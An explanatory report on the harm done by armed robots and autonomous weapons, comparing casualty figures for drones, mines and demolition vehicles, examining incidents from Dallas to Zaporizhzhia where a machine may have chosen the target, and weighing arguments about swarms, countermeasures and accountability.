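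The Jerusalem Post also points out that satellite images cannot show what destroyed a building, and that explosives planted by Hamas may have added to the damage. In August 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel used the vehicles because Hamas had put explosive devices in nearly every building in the evacuated areas, and detonating the vehicles set them off. Hamas denied this and said it could not have placed devices on such a scale. The military said it used what it calls engineering equipment only for "essential operational purposes". Ajith Sunghay of the UN human rights office said possible booby traps did not justify mass destruction, which could be a war crime if it was not militarily necessary.

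Israeli sources said the vehicle was chosen because it kept soldiers away from the buildings and replaced weapons that were running short, since the United States had paused deliveries of Mark 84 bombs and sales of the Caterpillar D9 bulldozers that Israel uses for demolition. An M113 with explosives could replace either because the job required only a great deal of energy next to a wall. The vehicle's own intelligence contributed almost nothing, because a person had chosen the building beforehand and the building did not move.

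Nobody has published a count of people killed by these vehicles. Most residents, but not all, fled after Israeli warnings. Hesham Badawi told Reuters that he received no warning before an M113 destroyed his five-storey house on 14 September, and that his relatives escaped "by a miracle". The explosion left him and 41 family members homeless, but none of them appears in a casualty record. Comparing robots by deaths and injuries therefore makes the heaviest ground robots look almost harmless, even though they destroyed homes on a scale that small drones cannot match.

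### The toll of mines

Land mines can do a lot of harm with almost no sensing and very little explosive. In 2025 mines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, according to *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. This was the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and 10% more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity.

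Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, more than any other country for the third year running, and Syria had 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties, and half of the civilians were children. Children pick up explosives more often than adults because they mistake them for toys.

The total includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to go off when an army fired them. These are not automatic weapons, so the total overstates the toll of mines in the strict sense. Improvised mines set off by their victims caused the largest single group of casualties, 1,530 people, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The campaign that publishes the report wants a worldwide ban, but it counts known cases and probably misses some in remote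 areas.

Mines can keep killing and wounding people after a war ends, whereas a drone's operator can stop attacking. Mine casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% in 2025, after the government of Bashar al-Assad had fallen, because people were returning to their homes and fields. The number of people mines hit depends on how many walk past them over many years, so the number of mines in the ground and the time they stay there matter more than each mine's tiny charge and lack of aim.

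Small drones in Ukraine are now killing and injuring civilians at about the same rate as mines and leftover explosives do worldwide. The drones killed or injured 2,855 civilians in the first half of 2026, or about 5,700 a year at that rate. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured about 5,800 civilians in 2025, if civilians made up 84% of their casualties. The drone figure covers one type of weapon in one country, but that country is at the height of a war, and the mine figure includes places where fighting ended long ago.

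The two categories have also begun to overlap. According to Heslop, some drones in Ukraine scatter small munitions that remain hidden until someone sets them off. If a person steps on one a month later, a monitor who finds only its remains will probably attribute the casualty to a mine rather than a drone. In its May figures, the UN attributes only 44 civilian casualties in Ukraine to mines and leftover explosives, so for now such errors must have little effect on the drone totals.

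### Why the share who die varies so much

Some of these records include the injured, while others count only the dead. The choice makes a large difference because the share of people who die after a weapon hits them varies widely.

| People hit | Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians in Ukraine, January–June 2026 | Short-range drones | 418 | 2,437 | 15% |
| Civilians in Ukraine, October 2026 | Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 22% |
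| Everyone worldwide, 2025 | Mines and leftover explosives | 1,955 | 4,930 | 28% |
| Everyone in Haiti, March 2025–January 2026 | Explosive quadcopters | 1,243 | 738 | 63% |
| Everyone in Haiti, March 2025–January 2026 | All weapons | 5,519 | 2,608 | 68% |

The worldwide figures for mines come from The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026) and leave out 44 people whose fate is unknown. The share of recorded drone casualties who died is four times as high for the Haitian drones as for the Ukrainian and Russian ones. The drones themselves are unlikely to be the reason, because 68% of the people hit by any weapon in Haiti died, slightly more than the share for drones. Wounded people in gang-held areas may avoid hospitals, where the police could find them, so monitors never hear of them. Many also have no hospital within reach. Some attackers, whatever weapon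 they use, also continue until the victim is dead.

The same caution applies to Heslop's estimate that three in four casualties on the Ukrainian battlefield die. About one in seven civilians hit by short-range drones in the same war dies. The drones and their charges are much the same, but an injured civilian can often reach a hospital, while a soldier may lie in a trench for a day as other drones search for him. Monitors also record light civilian injuries that an army would leave out of its own count.

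Counting only deaths would leave out 85% of the civilians hit by short-range drones in Ukraine. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) objects that global conflict statistics often use deaths alone and so leave out a large and growing number of survivors. Sudan has 1,630 verified drone deaths but no matching figure for the injured. The strikes there hit about 2,600 civilians in ten months if the share who died was as high as among drone victims in Haiti, and about 11,000 if it was as low as among civilians in Ukraine.

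## Cases in which a machine fired or chose the target

Police, journalists and military inquiries have tried to establish who or what chose the target in a few incidents. A person seems to have chosen the victim in Dallas and in Iran, and a part of the gun seems to have broken in South Africa. Software may have selected the target in Libya, near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The press has described most of these incidents as killings by robots.

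| Place and year | Machine | What the machine settled by itself | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2016 | Bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive | Nothing | 1 | None known |
| Near Tehran, 2020 | Machine gun on a parked pickup | Corrections to the aim | 1 | 1, by Iran's account |
| Lohatla, South Africa, 2007 | Anti-aircraft gun | Nothing, if the official inquiry was right | 9 | 15 |
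| Libya, 2020 | Kargu-2 quadcopters | Possibly the target | Unknown | Unknown |
| Near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Ten quadcopters | The targets, according to their developer | About 2 | Unknown |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Molniya attack drone | Probably which object to hit at a petrol station | 3 | 8 or 9 |

### The police robot in Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven, then held out for hours inside a college building. The police sent in a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, a wheeled bomb-disposal robot with a camera and an arm. It carried a pound (about 450 g) of C-4, a plastic explosive, to a wall next to Johnson, and the explosion killed him. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James 2016), a note for the US Congress, cites reports that no American police force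 had killed a suspect with such a robot before.

An officer drove the robot by remote control, and people made all the decisions, including whether to kill Johnson, where to put the charge and when to set it off. The police chief, David Brown, had asked his team for an idea, and he said they improvised this one in 15 to 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the department's training papers to suggest that anyone had thought of arming the robot before.

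The evidence is very good because the police openly described what they had done. Brown said the decision was not an ethical dilemma for him and that he would do it again, according to KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges*. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported that a grand jury examined the killing and brought no charges.

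C-4 is about a third more powerful than TNT, so the charge was equivalent to about 0.6 kg of TNT, less than most FPV drones carry. It was enough because the robot could place it within a few feet of a man who stayed where he was. Between 2006 and 2014 the US military gave police forces 479 bomb-disposal robots, according to James, so the robots were common long before anyone used one this way. Some of the experts James cites worried that killing at a distance would make deadly force too easy to use. Others saw no real difference between using the robot and using a police sniper's rifle.

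### The gun that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

On 27 November 2020 a machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's top nuclear scientist, in his car outside Tehran. The New York Times published the fullest account in 2021. According to TV7 Israel News, which retold it, the weapon was a one-ton robotic machine gun based on the Belgian FN MAG, which Israeli agents smuggled into Iran in pieces and assembled on the back of a pickup truck. A sniper more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) away watched Fakhrizadeh on a screen and fired 15 bullets in less than a minute.

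By this account, a person chose the victim and the moment to fire, and software adjusted the aim. The camera images took time to reach the sniper, and the software corrected for a total delay of 1.6 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels about 13 metres in that time, so a sniper who aimed at the picture without correction would have missed. The attack could hardly have worked on a moving car without the software.

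Iranian officials described a larger role for the machine. Ali Fadavi, deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said that the killers had used artificial intelligence and face recognition, and that the gun fired 13 shots without hurting Fakhrizadeh's wife, who sat 25 cm away (The Algemeiner, *Iran Says ‘Smart Satellite-Controlled Machine Gun’ Killed Top Nuclear Scientist*, 2020). He also said that four bullets hit Fakhrizadeh's security chief, who had thrown himself on the scientist (SpaceWar, *Iran says scientist killed by satellite controlled machine gun*).

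The evidence for face recognition is weak. Iran's defence ministry first said that Fakhrizadeh was caught in a firefight with his bodyguards, and the story changed over the following days. The killing also exposed gaps in Iranian security, so officials had a reason to describe a weapon that no bodyguard could have stopped. Yoav Galant, then a minister in Israel's security cabinet, said he was not aware that such technology existed and saw mainly "embarrassment on the Iranian side". Experts quoted in The Media Line's *Satellite-Operated Ambush in Iran Feasible, But Not Likely, Experts Say* thought a satellite-controlled gun was possible but unlikely.

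The later New York Times account makes remote control much more credible. It matches Iran's account on the satellite link and comes close on the number of shots, although Israel has never commented, according to Israel Hayom's *Was AI used to assassinate Iranian nuclear mastermind?* (2021). The wife's survival does not show whether software or a person chose the target, because a sniper with corrected aim could have spared her as easily as face recognition could.

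Fifteen rifle bullets of this kind carry only about 50 kJ in total, roughly a hundredth of the energy in a kilogram of TNT. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding out when Fakhrizadeh would drive past and getting a gun to the roadside, and people did both.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 the South African army was training at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, with eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, each with two 35 mm barrels. The guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and were aimed at targets on the ground. The crews were using live ammunition for the first time. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung round to the left and fired along the row. It killed nine soldiers and injured 15, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during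 operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

These guns have an electric mode, in which motors move the barrels and a computer keeps them within set limits, and a manual mode, in which the crew sights the gun and clamps the barrels in place. Lekota said the guns were in manual mode that day. If so, the machine did not choose a target. The crew decided to fire, and the gun turned towards people nobody had aimed at.

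Accounts of the burst differ widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), the first press report, described a gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota's statement gave 15 to 20 shots in under a second, but a later account of his remarks gave eight shells in two seconds. A barrel of this type fires about nine shells a second, so eight fits much better than 20. Either way, each shell hit more than one person on average, or three people if there were eight shells. The crews stood close together along the line of fire, and 35 mm shells can explode.

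The cause was in dispute from the start. ITWeb reported that the defence force looked into a possible software glitch, although its spokesman said people assumed the problem was mechanical. Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, suggested that a shell had exploded while stuck in the gun, which could have ignited other ammunition and spun the turret. He said it was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

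In January 2008 an army board of inquiry announced that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects the hand-operated drive. The board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, it said that the same part had failed in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police agreed that neither software nor negligence was to blame.

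Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He said his information pointed to missing end-stops, which are blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a safe arc and cut its power if it reaches the limit (Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*). Both explanations could be true, since a pin can break on a gun without end-stops.

The broken pins are fairly strong evidence, because they were physical parts and other guns had the same damage. But the army was investigating itself and had reason to blame a foreign manufacturer. There is no good evidence that software was involved. More automatic control might even have helped, because in electric mode the computer would have tried to keep the barrels within limits, though the broken gearbox might have stopped it from doing so.

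### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or its software can steer it using camera images. The maker, STM, advertised that the software could attack vehicles and people. In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, which had Turkish support, used drones against commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces.

A UN panel of experts described the attack in a 2021 report, writing that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had struck Haftar's convoys and soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

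The panel did not say that a robot had hunted down people by itself, though headlines soon did. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger piloted drone hit any particular convoy, and a weapon that can work without a data link may still use one. The panel also did not write that an autonomous drone had killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" comes straight after a mention of the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's retreating forces and seems to refer to those systems, though an article in The Verge took it to mean the forces themselves.

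Turkish military sources gave a different account. They told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, and that the drones travelled to the area by themselves but operators decided on each strike (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). The maker also denied that the Kargu-2 could attack autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, 2021). İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, said that Turkish forces had clear rules for giving the final order (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*).

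Neither side has good evidence. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the war and the pandemic forced the panel to work mostly from a distance, using witnesses and social media. It is hard to see how the panel could have known that the drones had no radio link without equipment to pick up radio signals. On the other side, Turkey had sent the drones in breach of an arms embargo, and the company was denying an ability it had advertised.

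Two specialists who spoke to The Verge read the same passage differently. Zak Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way, but that nobody knew if it had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the battle, so it would be hard to tell which weapon caused which casualties. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes that an autonomous drone looks just like any other, so a witness on the ground could not have settled whether the drones found their own targets.

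The law professor Hitoshi Nasu thinks whether the drone could distinguish a fighter from someone it must not attack is more important than the argument about a first death. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he gives the example of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, as some of Haftar's retreating soldiers may have been. Image recognition might not have detected this.

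### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist in a report published in June 2026 that his drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human direction. The attack took place in Ukraine two years earlier, he said. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, cut their communications and searched for targets in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode".

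By his account, the software found the targets and attacked them. People chose the area and the time, and instructed the drones to attack everything they found there. There was no video feed, so nobody could watch or stop the attack, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The instruction made the software's job much easier, because it only had to notice something worth hitting and did not need to distinguish a Russian from a Ukrainian, or a soldier from a medic. As with a minefield, it was almost entirely up to the people who launched the drones to judge who might be there.

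Piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that its drones had killed them (AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*). If one drone caused each death, two of the ten hit a soldier, about the same rate as ordinary FPV crews. This is a poor estimate of the hit rate, because other drones may have hit vehicles or wounded men who then crawled away.

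The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy is the only named source, and he inferred the cause of death from bodies seen from the air. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers around Chasiv Yar in 2024, so unless the team had checked the ground shortly before, the bodies may already have been there. A drone maker also gains publicity from such a story.

Two details make the claim more credible. It was an awkward admission, since Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Two deaths from ten drones is also a modest claim for someone who wants to impress customers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

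Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded the test must have shown that people do the job better. That is possible, but the ban is enough to explain why the company stopped. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government and drone makers were discussing whether to loosen the rules.

### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

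A pilot normally steers the Molniya, Russia's cheap fixed-wing attack drone, by radio. On 6 July 2026 one of about six flying together exploded in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no pilot had been steering it. Kramer (2026) described their findings in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

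Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, a civilian site in a city, 14 km from the front line. Once the drone was close, its software looked for a type of object it had learned to recognise, most likely the station's propane tanks. The software therefore probably chose what to hit at the station. This fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, although the software had much less to choose from than that of a drone searching a whole district.

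The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The regional governor first reported two people dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*), and the death toll later rose to three. The Guardian reported only one death, according to Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*, a Romanian news report.

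Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives investigators' reasons for believing that the drone was autonomous. The last column below lists what remains uncertain after each finding.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, but no antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody could steer the drone or pick its target in flight | Whether software picked the target or the drone flew to fixed coordinates |
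| No radio signals from any of the group | The same, from observation in flight | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | Enough computing power to recognise objects | What the computer was doing |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks without satellite navigation | Who or what picked the target |
| Code that listed types of target, such as propane tanks | The software could pick out an object by itself | Which object it was heading for on 6 July |

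The code is the most important finding, because the other findings would also fit a drone that navigates by camera to a fixed point. The computer alone is weak evidence, since it is a consumer product that sells from $249 and Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile. The specialists could read what was on the module because nobody had encrypted it.

However, everyone who examined the code works for Ukraine or alongside its authorities, and nobody has published the code. The wreckage that journalists photographed came from two other drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product but could not confirm what the software did.

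Earlier reports make the account more credible. Three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun to use an autonomous Molniya drone on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days after the deaths, Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) described one that Ukraine had shot down over the city. It had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. The main technical details were therefore public more than six weeks before the New York Times connected them with the three deaths. The investigators are probably right, though their account depends on one side in the war.

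Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were now "making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described the same drone as a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both descriptions can be true, because a program that only matches images to a list can still determine which object a weapon hits.

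The three people who died were near a wall that the software failed to avoid. The software did not select them, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A pilot with a clear picture would probably have steered round it, so poor machine guidance seems to have determined who died. Better guidance might not have saved lives, though. Burning propane releases about 11 times as much energy per kilogram as exploding TNT, if much more slowly, so a hit on full tanks at a busy petrol station could have killed more people than the crash did.

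### How such cases come to light

Less is known about other incidents. Russia used V2U drones, which also appear to pick their own targets, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Beskrestnov in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine has been testing drones that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

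Software can also change a target that a person has chosen. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the same error beside a crowd would have looked like a machine choosing to attack people.

The Dallas case shows that a robot with no judgement of its own can kill the person its operator wants dead. The Zaporizhzhia case makes it very likely that a cheap drone can kill people without anyone steering it or picking the exact target. How often this happens depends on how many similar machines were sent out and harmed nobody. One deadly flight out of 100 autonomous Molniyas sent to Zaporizhzhia that summer would be a rate of 1%, and one out of 1,000 would be 0.1%. Nobody outside the Russian army seems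 to know how many it sent.

The number of fatal cases is just as uncertain. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that an autonomous drone leaves no operator's log and no video. One that explodes usually destroys much of its own computer, so investigators learn most from drones that fail. The Russians appear to have thought of this, since the Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened its cover. The test near Chasiv Yar stayed out of the news for two years and became public only because the man who built the drones talked about it.

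Reports can also overstate a machine's autonomy. Manufacturers like to advertise it, officials may prefer to blame an unstoppable machine, and a country under attack has reason to make the enemy's weapons sound frightening. Iran's story of face recognition and the headlines about Libya both went further than the evidence.

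## Whether more intelligent weapons would do more harm

The software that probably chose the target in Zaporizhzhia was crude. Some researchers think crude software in cheap weapons is the main danger. Others worry more that software will let a few people launch thousands of weapons at once. Both groups want limits on autonomous weapons, but they differ on what they expect better software to do.

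### Cheap weapons with poor judgement

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The philosopher Jai Galliott objected that such weapons already existed and that the real worry was sentient robots. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had helped to publish the letter, replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) that "even stupid AI" in killer robots would be very bad. He wanted a ban to protect people from swarms of armed quadcopters, and wrote that the technology for them was practically on the shelves of hardware stores.

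Armed quadcopters have since arrived in huge numbers, but people steer nearly all of them, so their record is weak evidence about stupid AI, though it is good evidence that cheap hardware can do great harm. Land mines fit Walsh's remark better. They recognise nothing, yet mines and leftover explosives killed or injured nearly 7,000 people in 2025. Walsh uses the mine ban as a precedent because states had destroyed 46 million mines by the time he wrote. His example of South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun is doubtful. He described it as a machine that would kill anyone who did not clearly surrender, but according to SIPRI's later account, an operator decided whether to shoot.

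Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, made a related argument in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Stephen Hawking's warning that machines might supersede humans. Bishop feared that poorly designed autonomous weapons, pitted against each other, could very quickly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe. He also thought computers would never match the whole human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. That view has held up poorly, at least on mathematics, but his argument about weapons does not depend on it.

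Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, call this a "flash war" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They compare it to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a flash war could not be reversed. Nobody has yet recorded a flash war. The paper also describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rightly dismissed a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles in 1983. In the *Vincennes* case, the computer was right about the airliner and the crew was wrong. Two incidents can't establish whether computers or people make such mistakes more often.

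If armed robots do harm because of poor judgement, better software should reduce that harm, at least when it is accidental. Better software would not stop someone who wants to kill civilians, and it might help them.

### One supervisor for a hundred drones

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries mainly about how many of these weapons could be used at once. In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on risks from AI, showed diplomats in Geneva a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person and sets off three grams of explosive. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

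Three grams of TNT release about 13 kilojoules, a few times the energy of a rifle bullet. By the cube-root rule, the blast would reach only a tenth as far as that of a 3 kg FPV charge, so the drone would have to get extremely close to its target. In the film, nearly all the harm therefore depends on recognition and steering and very little on energy, which is the reverse of the strong claim.

Russell worries that the number of such weapons can grow without more people to use them. A rifle needs a soldier and a remote-controlled drone needs a pilot, so killing thousands of people this way takes a large organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the need for operators and the threat of jamming limit how many remote-controlled weapons an army can use, and that autonomous weapons could avoid both limits.

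An example with invented numbers shows how much the operator limit could matter. Ten people each carry out ten launches a day with drones that cost $500. Each launch sends one drone if they pilot the drones themselves, or a hundred if they only supervise them.

| | One pilot per drone | One supervisor per hundred drones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 |
| Most drones in the air at once | 10 | 1,000 |
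| Drones launched in a day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost of those drones | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Hits, if 15% hit | 15 | 1,500 |
| Hits, if 1% hit | 1 | 100 |

The software could be a hundred times less accurate than the pilots and still score as many hits. Walsh's and Russell's worries are therefore compatible, because stupid software can do a lot of damage if it costs little to copy.

However, the example leaves out most of the work on the ground. Ten thousand drones weighing 3 kg each have a total weight of 30 tonnes, and somebody has to transport, charge and launch them. To launch them all in eight hours, ten people would together have to launch one about every three seconds. They could not come close to that without more helpers or machines.

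Money and factories also set limits, which affect armies and small groups differently. If an army has enough pilots to fly half the drones it buys, removing the need for pilots can at most double its launches. Only a rich group with very few people would increase its launches anything like a hundredfold. The need for pilots therefore protects mainly against small, rich groups, though armies run short of pilots too, as Russia's failed drive to recruit students shows.

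Fibre-optic cable prevents jamming, but each drone still needs its own pilot. Terminal guidance frees the pilot for the last stretch of the flight. Software that also finds the targets would almost entirely remove the limit set by the number of pilots, but there is little evidence that anyone uses it on a large scale. The biggest autonomous group attack described so far, near Chasiv Yar, involved ten quadcopters. Even activists who want a ban say that armies have used such drones only in select instances, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026.

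Hendrycks and colleagues cite Libya in 2020 as the likely first use of fully autonomous drones in battle, but the UN panel's wording does not settle whether any were used that way. They also cite a simulated dogfight that year in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The dogfight is better evidence of what software can do, but the simulation did not include the mud, jamming and faulty charges that cause so many drones to fail in Ukraine.

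### Countermeasures and who could build a swarm

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied to the film in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, he argued that its story relied on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for mass killing, that no defence would work against them, that governments would fail to keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists would manage to launch huge coordinated attacks. He took the threat of a few homemade autonomous drones seriously, but found the scale of the film's attacks implausible.

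Events since 2022 have only partly supported Scharre's view. Governments now buy small explosive drones by the million, mainly to use against soldiers and vehicles, but Russian crews and Haitian security forces have also killed civilians with them. As Scharre expected, defenders have found countermeasures, including nets, jammers, shotguns and interceptor drones. By its own count, Ukraine stopped 91% of the Russian Lancet and Molniya drones near the front in one week in autumn 2026.

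If defenders stopped 91% of a thousand drones, 90 would still get through. Ukraine achieved that rate with an army that had spent years preparing, and a university campus has no such protection. Jamming, one of the cheapest defences, works much less well against a drone that needs no radio link. Nets would still work, especially against a drone carrying three grams of explosive, which could not blow a large hole in them.

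Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up so far, since no armed group is known to have launched thousands of drones at once. But the parts are getting easier to buy. Russia's autonomous Molniya ran on a cheap consumer computer, which governments cannot control the way they control missiles. Ahead of the November talks, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states ban them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

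### Whether drones have transformed war

Some scholars doubt that new weapons change war as much as their makers and critics expect. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. They argued that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming unless other forces support them. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the fighting in Ukraine looked more like the world wars than a revolution in warfare.

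Later evidence supports the argument that armies adapt to new weapons. Each new way of steering a drone has led to a new way of stopping it, and infantry still have to hold the ground. The evidence on casualties fits that argument less well, since drones now cause most of the deaths and injuries among soldiers in Ukraine. But a weapon can cause most of the casualties without deciding who wins. Drones may also have replaced shells that would have hit some of the same people, so their share of casualties does not show how many casualties they added.

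The contest between hiding and finding suggests that any gain in accuracy from intelligent weapons will shrink once the other side responds. Defenders can also use software, as Ukraine does in its automated interceptors, and every Shahed drone those interceptors stop reduces harm.

### Better aim and more attacks

Russia's delegate told a UN preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce the negative effects of fighting, according to a United Nations transcript. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that such weapons could be more precise. Greater precision can reduce harm, for example when a weapon hits the right vehicle and spares the bus behind it.

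The number of bystanders killed also depends on how often an army attacks. If software halved the number of bystanders killed in each attack and the army attacked five times as often, it would kill two and a half times as many bystanders. Whether an army attacks more often depends on what limited its attacks before. An army that had too few pilots would attack more, but one that had few lawful targets might not.

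Hendrycks and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make wars more likely, because a government could attack without risking its own soldiers and so face less opposition at home. They note that remote-controlled weapons already offer this advantage, but on a smaller scale because they need operators. The argument is plausible but very hard to test, since no government has yet fought a war mostly with autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine both use drones on a vast scale, yet both have lost large numbers of soldiers.

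### Who answers for what a robot does

Ron Chrisley has both a philosophical and a practical objection to describing robots as killers. The practical one is that as robots appear to act on their own, people will be tempted to divide the blame between the robot and its makers and users, and the robot will become a scapegoat. He would ask how to "morally make robots" instead of how to make moral robots. Designers would then build their own moral judgement into the machine, as they do with other products, instead of giving it laws that it needs common sense to apply.

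The UN experts took the same position in their December 2025 draft, writing that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Hendrycks and colleagues fear that commanders will still blame violations of the laws of war on failures in their automated systems. That would weaken accountability, one of the few things that restrain commanders who see an advantage in breaking those laws.

Even a commander who accepts responsibility may be unable to do what the law requires. The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to verify their targets. Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the target's legal status, and choosing which particular person or object to strike. Sari concludes that nobody can complete this duty when they switch on an autonomous weapon, because the particular target is not yet known. The operator in Zaporizhzhia could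 check that the site was a petrol station, but could not check who would be standing beside the wall the drone hit.

Chrisley's argument therefore settles who should answer for the harm. It is relevant to how much harm there will be only if people take more care when they expect to answer for an attack.

### Limits on control

The UN experts' text limits autonomous weapons mainly through human control. The group's chair, In den Bosch, gave an example of which weapons it covers, recorded in a United Nations transcript. A particular enemy formation picked out by the people planning an attack is a specific group of targets, but if they give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. By that reading, the Molniya that searched for a type of object at the petrol station would count.

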